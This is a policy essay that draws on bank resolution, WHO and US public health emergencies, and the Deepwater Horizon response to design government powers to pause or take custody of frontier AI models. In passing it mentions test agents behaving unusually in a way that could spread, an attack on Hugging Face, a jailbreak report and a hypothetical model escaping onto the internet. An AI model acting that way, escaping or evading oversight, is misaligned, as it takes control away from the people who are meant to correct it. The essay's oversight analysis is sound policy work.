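Banking has the most detailed rules for taking control of a private company in an emergency. In a process called resolution, regulators take over a failing bank, keep its essential services running, and sell or wind up the rest. American law sets numerical thresholds for some of the triggers, names the authority that takes control, and protects directors who agree to a takeover. In 2023 three large American banks failed within two months and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse needed a rescue, which provided good evidence of how the rules work in a crisis.

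### Why a bank cannot wait for a bankruptcy court

When an ordinary company goes bankrupt, a court freezes its debts while it negotiates with its creditors, often for months. An airline, for example, can keep flying in the meantime. A bank cannot keep operating with its debts frozen, because those debts include its customers' deposits, which are payable on demand. It has put most of that money into loans and bonds that take years to repay. If a court froze the deposits, employers could not pay wages, and customers of similar banks would rush to withdraw their money.

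American law therefore keeps insured banks out of the bankruptcy courts. The authority that licensed the bank closes it, usually on a Friday, and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC is the government agency that insures deposits up to at least $250,000 per customer at each bank. Over the weekend, it tries to sell the failed bank to a healthy one so that customers can use their accounts on Monday. If it finds no buyer, it can move the deposits and sound assets into a temporary "bridge bank" and run that bank while it keeps looking. Or it can pay the insured depositors and sell the assets piece by piece.

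A receiver has stop power, direction power and custody. It can close a business line, give orders to the staff and sell the bank's property without asking the owners.

### Falling capital and the 90-day rule

Regulators have to act before a bank fails if its capital falls too low. Capital is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses. In the 1980s regulators had often let insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with rules known as prompt corrective action. They sort banks into five categories, as the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets out:

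| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Significantly above every required minimum | No special measures |
| Adequately capitalised | Meets every minimum | No special measures |
| Undercapitalised | Below any minimum | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Far below any minimum | The regulator must also take at least one stronger measure, such as forcing the bank to sell shares, merge or dismiss directors |
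| Critically undercapitalised | Below a floor that regulators must set at 2% of total assets or higher | The regulator must appoint a receiver or a conservator within 90 days, or justify an alternative |

The regulator can depart from the 90-day rule if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why another course would work better, but that decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank's capital is still critically low about a year after it first fell that far, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that meets several tests of recovery and that both the regulator and the head of the FDIC certify as viable.

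The rule thus requires a regulator to justify waiting. Under the two American AI bills, an official would instead have to justify acting and could let any danger continue without explanation. A handover commitment could copy the banking rule by making a pause automatic once a trigger occurs, unless the receiving authority gives written reasons for letting the model run.

A bank can also recover from the early stages. Any company that controls an undercapitalised bank must guarantee that the bank will follow its plan until it has been adequately capitalised, on average, for four quarters in a row. Anyone with the accounts can check whether the bank has met this return condition. But the check depends on a number that the bank and the regulator calculate in the same way, and nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

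### Who must agree to a takeover under Title II

Prompt corrective action applies to insured banks but not to the financial groups that own them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers deepened a worldwide panic when it filed for ordinary bankruptcy in September 2008. Two years later, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, whose Title II lets the FDIC take over a large financial group. The law firm Freshfields describes Title II as a backup for cases where ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability.

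The U.S. Code lays down the procedure:

1. Two agencies recommend a takeover. At least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's directors must vote for it. They have to explain why bankruptcy would not be appropriate and how likely a private rescue is. For securities brokers and insurers, other officials take the FDIC's place in the vote.

2. The treasury secretary decides, in consultation with the president. The secretary must make seven findings, including that the company is "in default or in danger of default", that its failure would seriously harm financial stability and that no viable private alternative exists.

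3. The company consents or contests. If its board agrees, the secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. Otherwise the secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington, under seal.

4. The court has 24 hours. It holds a confidential hearing at which the company may oppose the takeover. If the judge has not ruled in time, the government wins automatically. If the judge rules against the government, the secretary can correct the petition and file it again immediately.

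5. The company may appeal within 30 days, but only if its board did not consent. No court can suspend the takeover during the appeal.

The court may examine only the secretary's findings that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or close to it. A company therefore cannot argue in court that its failure would do little harm. The court can reject the two findings only if they are "arbitrary and capricious", a test that favours the government. The proceedings are secret to prevent a run, and anyone who recklessly discloses them risks up to five years in prison.

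Under the AI bills, by contrast, a company could challenge an emergency order only after it took effect. Holding a hearing first is fairer, but the July attack on Hugging Face moved faster than a 24-hour review would. An AI law could perhaps let an official order a short halt at once, because the company can restart a model, but require a judge's approval before the official takes custody of the weights.

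Contesting the takeover may delay it by only a day. A board that consents gives up the company's right to appeal, but under the U.S. Code, directors who consent in good faith are not liable to shareholders or creditors for doing so. Without this protection, shareholders who had lost everything could sue the directors for giving in too early, so cautious directors would contest every takeover.

Congress could copy this clause for AI almost word for word. Doing so would have few drawbacks and would remove one reason for directors to refuse a justified request, though American law may already protect them to some extent.

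Once in charge, the FDIC has all the powers of the company's shareholders, directors and officers. It can run the business, merge it with another or transfer its assets without anyone's consent. It must remove the managers and directors responsible for the failure, and it can pay shareholders only after everyone else. The treasury secretary has to notify congressional leaders within 24 hours of the appointment, and the FDIC must report on its plans within 60 days. The receivership ends after three years, with up to two one-year extensions and further time only to finish lawsuits.

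Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators liquidate a failing company and never return it to its old owners. Title II therefore offers no model for returning control to an AI developer that has repaired its system.

The takeover process is also unproven for the most important banks. Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, said in April 2024 that the United States had not yet carried out an orderly resolution of a global bank (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Until it did, he said, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done."

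### Living wills

Large banks must write plans for their own failure, called resolution plans or living wills. *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, a speech Hill (2025) gave as acting chairman of the FDIC, describes two kinds. One covers a whole financial group, assumes an ordinary bankruptcy and aims to protect the financial system. The other covers only the insured bank and gives the FDIC the practical information it needs to run or sell the bank. The requirement for the second kind dates from 2012 and applies to banks with at least $50 billion in assets (FDIC, 2024).

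The FDIC had some of these plans when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, but they were of little use. The agency had not finished its first review of the plans that banks had filed the previous December, according to American Banker's opinion article *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*, which suggests that the FDIC had asked for too much information. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) examined the agency's preparations. It found that the FDIC had too few staff, inadequate technology and poor coordination between its divisions, and that the speed of the failures made these problems worse, according to the summary in the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC not ready to handle regional bank failures* (2024).

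In April 2025 the FDIC stopped requiring banks to speculate at length about how they might fail or to build their plans around a bridge bank. It kept a requirement that a bank be able to quickly set up an online data room where possible buyers can inspect its records. Hill would rather test what a bank can do than collect documents, arguing, for example, that a list of key employees in an old plan is less useful than the ability to produce a correct one on the day the bank fails.

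This part of banking law would be among the easiest to adapt to AI. A developer's living will could record where every copy of a model is running, who can stop each one, and which hospitals or network defenders would need warning or a replacement. A written inventory might be out of date within a week, and OpenAI had trouble finding every version of its own research model in July. Rather than rely on the inventory alone, the receiving authority could ask the company, without notice, to find and pause a harmless test model, and time the response. The authority would also need enough trained staff to use the plan, and the FDIC had too few.

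### Contracts that make trading partners wait

A weekend takeover can still fail if the bank's trading partners end their contracts with it before Monday. Large banks hold huge numbers of derivatives, such as swaps of fixed interest payments for variable ones. Standard contracts let either side end the deal and keep the collateral if the other side becomes insolvent, and often if its parent company does. Bankruptcy law generally exempts derivatives from its freeze on debt collection. Lehman's trading partners used these rights on a vast scale in 2008, making its collapse more disorderly.

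Title II makes a failed firm's contract partners wait until 5pm on the next business day before they can end their contracts because of the failure. If the FDIC moves the contracts to a sound company by then, the partners lose that right. But a court in London might not apply an American statute to a contract under English law. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, therefore published a protocol in 2014 and a broader version in 2015. Firms that sign it agree to respect such a delay, known as a stay, whichever country's law governs the contract. They also accept limits on ending a contract with a healthy subsidiary only because its American parent has filed for bankruptcy. Signing once amends a firm's existing contracts with everyone else who has signed.

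The largest international banks signed first. Many investment funds held back because signing meant giving up a valuable right and getting nothing in return. In 2017 American regulators required the biggest banks to include similar terms in their contracts, so the funds had to accept them or trade elsewhere.

An AI developer could use the same device. An order to suspend a model might put the company in breach of its customer contracts, and a lender or a supplier of computing power might treat the order as grounds to withdraw, just when engineers needed servers to find the fault. The developer's contracts could bar anyone, for a fixed period of perhaps two weeks, from ending the agreement or claiming damages because of a handover. Customers could still try a rival's model during that period. The funds' reluctance also suggests that customers might refuse such a clause unless every developer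 insisted on it or a regulator required it.

### How Silicon Valley Bank passed its capital tests and failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. By the end of 2022, more than 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it exclude losses on bonds it meant to hold to maturity from its capital ratios. So its parent company still reported a main capital ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of similar size, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

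On 8 March 2023 the parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits and nearly three times the bank's capital. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

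Prompt corrective action played no part in this. Its deadlines run to weeks and months, and the bank failed within two days of its announcement, before its reported capital had triggered any of the measures. The law lets regulators treat an unsafe bank as if it were in a lower capital category, but they can only move a well-capitalised bank down to "adequately capitalised", which has few consequences.

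Supervisors had seen other warnings. In 2021 examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in how the bank tested its ability to survive heavy withdrawals. Officials told the GAO that the bank had three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average for its group. Supervisors began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve's summary of its own review, describes its supervisors as "too deliberative" and too focused on accumulating evidence. It also reports that when the bank's internal measures showed too much risk, managers changed the assumptions behind the measures. AI developers that rewrite their thresholds could be suspected of doing the same.

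The GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on things other than capital, such as exposure to interest rates or poor management. In 2011 it asked regulators to consider such triggers, but they decided not to recommend them. FDIC officials objected that the factors behind one crisis may be irrelevant to the next, and the Federal Reserve worried that precise criteria would limit its examiners' judgement. Both objections have some merit, but in the preceding years examiners had wide discretion and did not use it. Indicators that lag behind the danger are likely to be a problem for AI as well.

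The Federal Reserve acted too late even though bank examiners have decades of experience, legal access to banks' books and a common rating system. This is discouraging for AI, because an authority that took over decisions about an AI model would start with much less. It might have only a few months of reports from embedded evaluators, about a technology that changes faster than banking.

The takeover had mixed results. Customers regained access to their money on Monday 13 March, but only after the government had promised to protect even the uninsured deposits. Silicon Valley Bank's bridge bank then lost many of its deposits, as did the bridge bank for Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. Hill compares a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube" because it loses value until someone buys it. In 2023 the FDIC's receiverships took on $273 billion in borrowing from the Federal Reserve, and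 the penalty rate alone on those loans cost the insurance fund about $1 billion. By May the FDIC had lowered its estimate of the total cost of Silicon Valley Bank's failure to the fund from $20 billion to $16.1 billion.

An AI developer under outside control could similarly lose value if customers and researchers left. That is a reason to keep a handover short and to choose in advance who would run essential services during it.

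### Why Switzerland did not use its plan for Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system, and Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for it. The plan was to wipe out the shareholders and turn certain bonds into new shares, a method called a bail-in, so that the bank could open after the weekend with new capital. Instead, on Sunday 19 March 2023, the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with extraordinary state support.

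The plan had at least one serious gap. Some of the bonds belonged to American investors, and staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that a bail-in would face legal challenges under American securities law, according to an international review that Hill cites. It is unclear how much this influenced the Swiss. Regulators had prepared for such a failure for years, but a foreign law could still have obstructed the plan on the weekend they needed it. An AI developer with data centres and customers in several countries could face the same problem.

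As part of the rescue, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its "additional tier 1" (AT1) bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Such bonds pay high interest because investors can lose everything if the conditions in the contract are met. The government had just adopted an emergency ordinance and amended it on the day of FINMA's order, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received shares in UBS.

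On 1 October 2025 the court ruled that the write-off had no legal basis. According to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), the court found that Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements in March 2023, so the event that the contracts required for a write-off had not occurred. It also held that the relevant article of the emergency ordinance was unconstitutional. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal, noting that the write-off was part of a larger package to stabilise the bank. According to Lindemann Law, the Federal Supreme Court has put the ruling on hold in the meantime, so the bonds remain worthless.

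The authorities have done better in related cases. In July 2026, a New York appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland (Frank, 2026, *CS-Übernahme*). The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, according to *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026). In October the same court ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled or cut bonuses for the bank's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). The case about the bonds was still pending on 22 October (Bilanz, 2026, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*). The other rulings may help FINMA, but they do not settle whether the conditions in the bond contracts applied.

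The Swiss authorities may have been right to choose the merger, since it prevented a disorderly collapse, but their improvising led to more than three years of litigation. The dispute over the bonds also shows a risk of handover commitments written as contracts. If the contract specifies one trigger and the authority acts on a different danger, the authority may have to defend even a sensible decision in court long after the emergency.

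### What banks get in return

Banks accept these powers partly because they get deposit insurance in exchange. Customers are more willing to leave their money in a bank they know little about if their deposits are insured, which gives the bank a cheap and fairly stable source of funds. The bank, for its part, pays premiums, lets examiners inspect it and accepts that the government may one day seize it. Few ordinary high-street banks would refuse these terms, because they could hardly attract customers without the insurance.

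AI developers can raise money and sell their models without a government guarantee. Legislators could try to create a similar bargain, for example by offering large public contracts or liability limits only to companies that sign a handover commitment. A leading developer might decide it needs neither. Without such a bargain, a government has to rely on law or on the kind of pressure it put on OpenAI in June 2026.

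The owners' incentives also differ. By the time the FDIC takes over a bank, its shares are usually worth little, so its shareholders have little left to protect. An AI developer could be at its most valuable during the emergency, because the ability that alarms officials, such as finding flaws in software, may be the one customers most want to buy. Its directors would have more to lose by consenting than a failing bank's directors do, and protection from lawsuits might not be enough to persuade them. They would probably also want to know when they would get the model back and what test would decide it.

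## How public health emergencies are declared and ended

Many public health emergency measures lapse unless an official renews them. Emergency recommendations from the World Health Organization (WHO) last three months, and an American public health emergency lasts 90 days. Health authorities also depend on early reports from governments that may be harmed by making them. An AI regulator would similarly depend on reports from developers that may be harmed by making them.

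### What governments must report to WHO

The International Health Regulations set out how 196 countries must handle diseases and other health risks that could cross borders, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The 1969 version covered only six diseases, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* recounts. It was little help in 2003, when a new disease, SARS, spread from China. Governments therefore rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any dangerous event, and agreed on four questions to ask about it:

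- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If it answers yes to any two of the assessment's questions, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, it must always notify WHO.

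This test requires judgement but no proof of a catastrophe. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI might have had to report the security alert of 27 June 2026, because its test agents' behaviour was unusual and could plausibly spread beyond the company.

### Who declares an international emergency

WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if an event is extraordinary, threatens to spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general makes this decision with advice from a committee of outside experts. If the affected country agrees that there is an emergency, the director-general can declare it at once and ask the committee only what to recommend. If the country and the director-general still disagree after 48 hours, the committee must also advise on whether to declare an emergency.

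In May 2026 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, used the faster route and became the first person in the post to declare an emergency before convening the committee, according to WHO (2026). On 15 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo had announced an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros consulted the Congolese and Ugandan health ministers and declared the emergency on 17 May. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo and two in Uganda, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) says the evidence pointed to a much larger outbreak. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with Tedros.

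An AI agreement could divide the work the same way. If a developer accepted that its model was dangerous, the authority could order a halt immediately and consult experts about next steps. If the developer objected, an independent panel could advise the authority within a short, fixed time. The commerce secretary had no such panel to consult in June.

WHO's temporary recommendations are only advice, and WHO cannot punish a country that ignores them. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) asked Congo and Uganda to isolate patients, monitor their contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers. It also asked all countries to report quarterly on what they had done.

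The recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general extends or replaces them. The first set, issued on 22 May, was due to lapse on 22 August, but its replacement came on 24 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). The third set came on 25 November, a day after the second was due to lapse, judging by the dates in Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Unless WHO extended the earlier sets, its advice lapsed twice during the epidemic. A short lapse hardly matters for advice, but if an order to halt an AI model lapsed for two days, the developer could legally restart it. An AI law could prevent this by keeping the old order in force for a few days while officials finish a late review.

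The emergency itself continues until the director-general ends it, normally on the committee's advice, with no fixed expiry date. The affected country can ask the director-general to end it. The regulations set no numerical test for when an emergency should end.

### Late declarations in 2014 and 2020

WHO learned of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not convene its committee until August and declared an emergency on the 8th, after countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

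WHO officials worried in June that a declaration could anger the affected countries and damage their economies, according to internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press. WHO may also have been more cautious because critics had accused it of overreacting to the relatively mild flu pandemic of 2009.

The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and on both days its members disagreed about whether to declare an emergency. Several thought it was too early because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of a declaration, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare an emergency until the committee met again on 30 January. In that week the number of confirmed cases in China rose from about 560 to more than 7,700.

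An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. The delay may therefore have mattered less than how governments responded to the declaration.

Tedros could have declared an emergency on 23 January despite the split, because the committee only advises. He did so for mpox in July 2022, although nine committee members were against it and six were in favour. In both cases, the rules allowed him to act before the experts were sure but did not require it. A handover commitment could therefore specify what happens if the experts are divided, such as a short pause and another meeting within days.

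### The new "pandemic emergency"

Since 19 September 2025 WHO has had a second level of alert, the pandemic emergency. The World Health Assembly's *International Health Regulations (2005)* defines it as an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely within several countries or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also be overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial disruption, or be at high risk of both, and it must require rapid international action across government and society. Even at this level, WHO can't order a country to close its borders or impose a lockdown.

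The new level only partly solves the problem of January 2020, when the committee wanted something milder than a full emergency. It is above the old level, though it may make the old level look less drastic. In May 2026 Tedros was able to declare an emergency and say in the same statement that it was not a pandemic emergency. Health Policy Watch reported that the committee rated the global risk as low.

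Graded levels would be useful for AI because officials may hesitate to use a power that can only shut everything down. A suspicious test result might justify an order to preserve records and share evidence, while an AI model's escape onto the internet might justify halting a whole group of tests. The lowest level is probably the most important because officials would have to use it when they had the least information.

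Amendments to the regulations take effect automatically for every country that does not reject them by a deadline. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June 2024 the US State Department praised the 2024 amendments for respecting national sovereignty. The next administration rejected them in July 2025, saying they threatened American sovereignty. Italy and Israel also announced rejections. Countries that opt out remain under the earlier version, so governments now work under two sets of rules. An opt-out could weaken an international AI authority much more, because a few countries host nearly all the frontier developers.

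### Why governments hesitate to report

The fourth question in the reporting test is about travel and trade restrictions, which can harm the country that reports. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and told WHO, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants.

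WHO tries to limit the harm to countries that report outbreaks. In May 2026 it thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" and told other countries not to close their borders. It argued that border closures come from fear and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. But WHO cannot enforce this advice. During the 2014 epidemic, almost a quarter of its members imposed travel bans or other restrictions that it had not recommended.

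The regulations also let WHO act on information from other sources. WHO first heard of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 through a notice on the city health commission's website, and then asked the Chinese government to verify it. Governments are supposed to give a first answer within 24 hours, but China took about two days.

AI developers have similar reasons not to report problems. Anthropic lost the use of two models within a day of Amazon telling officials about a jailbreak, which may make developers slow to report the next one. An authority could make reporting less risky for them by keeping early reports confidential and responding mildly at first. It could also accept reports from employees, cloud providers and victims such as Hugging Face, as WHO accepts unofficial reports.

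### What an American declaration unlocks

Under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the US health secretary can declare a public health emergency after consulting whichever health officials the secretary thinks necessary. The secretary doesn't need a request from a state or the approval of Congress, but must notify Congress within 48 hours. The emergency ends after 90 days or when the secretary declares it over, whichever comes first. The secretary can renew it on the same facts for 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals.

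The secretary can also declare an emergency before people fall ill. *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), gives the example of a declaration before a hurricane makes landfall.

The declaration mostly releases money and relaxes rules. The secretary can make grants, sign contracts, extend reporting deadlines and hire temporary staff without the usual competition. Elsea, Sykes and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act*, found 16 other sections of federal law that such a declaration can activate. Few of them let the government compel a company to do anything, and those that do mainly concern information. Most of the powers people associate with the COVID-19 pandemic have another legal basis:

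| Power | Who uses it | Does it need a section 319 declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Make drug companies report how much they have produced | Health secretary | Yes |
| Relax the rules of public health insurance schemes | Health secretary | Yes, along with an emergency or disaster declaration by the president |
| Allow the use of an unapproved drug or vaccine | Food and Drug Administration | No, it needs a different declaration |
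| Protect vaccine makers from most lawsuits | Health secretary | No, it needs a different declaration |
| Make companies put government orders for medical supplies first | President | No |
| Quarantine travellers | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | No |
| Close businesses and schools | Mainly state and local governments | No |

Emergency powers are harder to abuse when each is granted separately, since an official who wants money for research does not also gain the power to quarantine people. But officials then take longer to obtain all the powers they need, and may find in a crisis that they lack one. The risk of abuse is also a reason to require a separate finding before an authority takes custody of an AI model's weights.

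### How automatic expiry worked in practice

The US health secretary declared the COVID-19 emergency on 31 January 2020 and backdated it to 27 January. Successive secretaries renewed it about a dozen times, and it ended on 11 May 2023. WHO had ended its own emergency six days earlier.

A long pandemic justified at least some of these renewals. But Congress had also made the declaration harder to end by tying extra benefits to it. For example, states receiving additional federal money could not remove most people from Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, during the emergency. Ending it therefore meant planning for states to recheck the eligibility of millions of people. Health secretaries have also kept renewing an emergency over opioid addiction, first declared in 2017.

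The record is worse for national emergencies, which the president declares under a different law. These expire after a year unless the president renews them. Elsea and colleagues counted 36 in force in July 2020, including some that presidents had renewed for decades. Each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but neither had met under that requirement before 2019. Congress would probably also need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

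Automatic expiry is a weak limit if the official who declared the emergency can renew it alone and without new evidence. The official must still sign a renewal on a known date, though, and opponents can challenge that decision. Anthropic had no such date to wait for in June. The limit would be stronger if a different body had to approve the second or third renewal, or if the authority had to produce current evidence each time, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

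### The eviction ban that went too far

In September 2020 the CDC banned landlords across the United States from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. The agency argued that evicted people would move into crowded homes or shelters and spread the virus. It relied on a provision of the same 1944 act other than section 319. That provision allows measures to stop disease spreading between states, and lists fumigation, disinfection and the destruction of infected animals as examples.

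The CDC extended the eviction ban several times. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left it in place by five votes to four, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the five, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority and would need clear authorisation from Congress to continue the ban past July. Congress did not act, but on 3 August the CDC issued a new ban for areas with high transmission, which covered most of the country.

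On 26 August the court voted six to three to allow evictions to resume. The majority wrote that it "strains credulity" to believe the act gave the CDC such sweeping authority, and asked whether the agency could also require free grocery deliveries to sick or vulnerable people. The three dissenting judges thought the act's wording was broad enough to cover the ban and pointed to the rising number of infections.

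The June 2026 order against Anthropic has a similar weakness, because officials used an export law to take a product off the domestic market. A court might give them more latitude on national security than it gave the CDC on housing. But the CDC's eviction ban lasted almost a year before the Supreme Court ended it. When officials stretch a law, they can restrict people for a long time even if the restriction is unlawful, and a court can end it while they still think they need it. Developers and the government would both be better off with a statute written for AI emergencies.

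### The cost of slow and narrow powers

Limits on emergency powers can also lead to deaths. In 2014 Ebola spread for months while WHO hesitated to declare an emergency. The federal eviction ban may have saved lives even if it was unlawful. Kathryn Leifheit and other researchers estimated in 2021 that about 10,700 more people died by early September 2020 because 27 states had let their own eviction bans lapse. The figure is uncertain because the states they compared also differed in other ways, but it is plausible that some people died because the bans ended.

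This is a good argument for letting an authority act early on incomplete evidence, but a weaker one for letting it continue indefinitely on the same evidence. A law could allow a brief halt on reasonable suspicion and require stronger grounds for each extension. Even a day may be too long to wait during an AI attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

An early declaration also achieves little if nobody can act on it. Tedros declared the 2026 Ebola emergency two days after Congo announced the outbreak, yet by 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus had been circulating before anyone detected it, and armed conflict kept health workers away from patients. An AI authority might be able to stop a model in one company's data centres much faster than WHO can stop an epidemic, if the authority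 knew where the model was running.

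## How governments direct oil companies and shipowners after accidents

After a major oil spill, the US government can take command of the response without taking over the oil company. A federal official gives the orders, and the company supplies the engineers, the ships and the money. This kind of direction power partly answers the objection that officials could not run an AI laboratory, because they would not have to run it. They would still have to know enough to judge what its engineers proposed. During the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, American officials took more than a month to learn enough to judge the company's proposals.

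### The federal on-scene coordinator

Under the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability* section, the president must direct all public and private efforts to deal with a spill that substantially threatens public health or welfare. A federal on-scene coordinator, usually a Coast Guard officer at sea, carries out this duty. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Response to substantial threats to public health or welfare* (2011), the coordinator decides whether a spill is that serious based on its size, its character and the nature of the threat. For less serious spills, the coordinator can leave the company in charge as long as it properly carries out its response plan.

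The company has to pay for the clean-up, and a federal fund can cover the costs in the meantime. A company that disobeys an order without sufficient cause faces a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, or up to three times the costs the fund incurs as a result. The first penalty would be small for a large oil company, but the second grows with the cost of the clean-up. The coordinator also decides when all the oil has been removed, after consulting the governors of the affected states.

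### Four or five regulators in Houston

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. Eleven workers died, and the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, sank two days later. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days from a wellhead 5,000 feet below the surface. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by the staff of the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, reconstructs the effort to close the well, largely from interviews.

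Under the formal chain of command, BP wrote a detailed procedure for each operation at the well. Officials from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, checked it at BP's offices in Houston. The MMS regional director or his deputy then reviewed it in Louisiana, and the coordinator, Rear Admiral Mary Landry, gave final approval. The roles were less distinct in practice. According to a commission account on the website of IADC, a drilling trade body, a BP employee sometimes supervised Coast Guard or other federal responders.

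The officials could refuse an operation but could hardly judge whether it would work. MMS had at most five employees overseeing BP in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. The employees looked for safety hazards and rule violations but did not propose alternatives or estimate the chance of success. Two MMS employees recalled senior officials asking what they would do if the government took over the whole effort. Both said they would hire a major oil company.

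In early May BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome towards the larger of two leaks, hoping to funnel the oil up to a ship. It had told the Interior Department that the chance of success was "Medium/High". Experts elsewhere in the industry expected gas and cold seawater to form an icy slush and block the dome, and this happened before BP had got it into position. No official had properly reviewed BP's plan for dealing with the slush. A better review might not have changed much, since BP had nothing else ready to try, but the government would have known how likely the dome was to fail.

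### How federal scientists gained a say

On 10 May President Obama told the energy secretary, Steven Chu, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, to form a team to work with BP. Engineers from three national laboratories were already in Houston. At first they gave the government little extra control, because they had to learn petroleum engineering and had no formal place in the chain of command. They worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's building and the regulators on the third, and one regulator who stayed until early July never dealt with the laboratory engineers. BP answered the scientists' questions but did not volunteer data, so the scientists had to know what to ask for.

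The most important missing number was the rate of flow. Until 27 May, the government's official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day. It later estimated that the flow in early May had been about 60,000. BP's next plan was to pump heavy mud into the top of the well to force the oil back down. On the day pumping began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the plan would not work if the flow exceeded 13,000 barrels a day. The official replied that a new government estimate would put the minimum at 12,000 to 25,000. The engineer thought there might be some margin, and the operation went ahead.

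It failed on three consecutive days. BP also fired rubber and other debris into the well, although one of its staff had assured Chu's team that this was "not an option under consideration".

BP had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate of the oil flow, because the law sets fines for spills by the barrel. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had said about the flow. An AI developer may likewise face larger penalties if its own evidence shows that an incident was serious.

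On the night of 28 May, BP's engineers met, partly behind closed doors, to work out why the mud had failed. Coast Guard admiral Kevin Cook and MMS regional director Lars Herbst walked into one of the meetings and said they had a right to be there. The commission's staff call this a turning point.

BP thought the mud had probably escaped through damaged parts of the well. If so, closing the well at the top might push oil out through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. After their own analysis, the laboratories doubted that much mud had escaped that way, but they agreed that the danger was plausible. BP and the government therefore set aside closing the well and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists now think it more likely that the flow was too strong for the mud to stop. With a better measurement of the flow in May, officials might have approved a cap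 sooner, although BP would still have needed time to prepare one.

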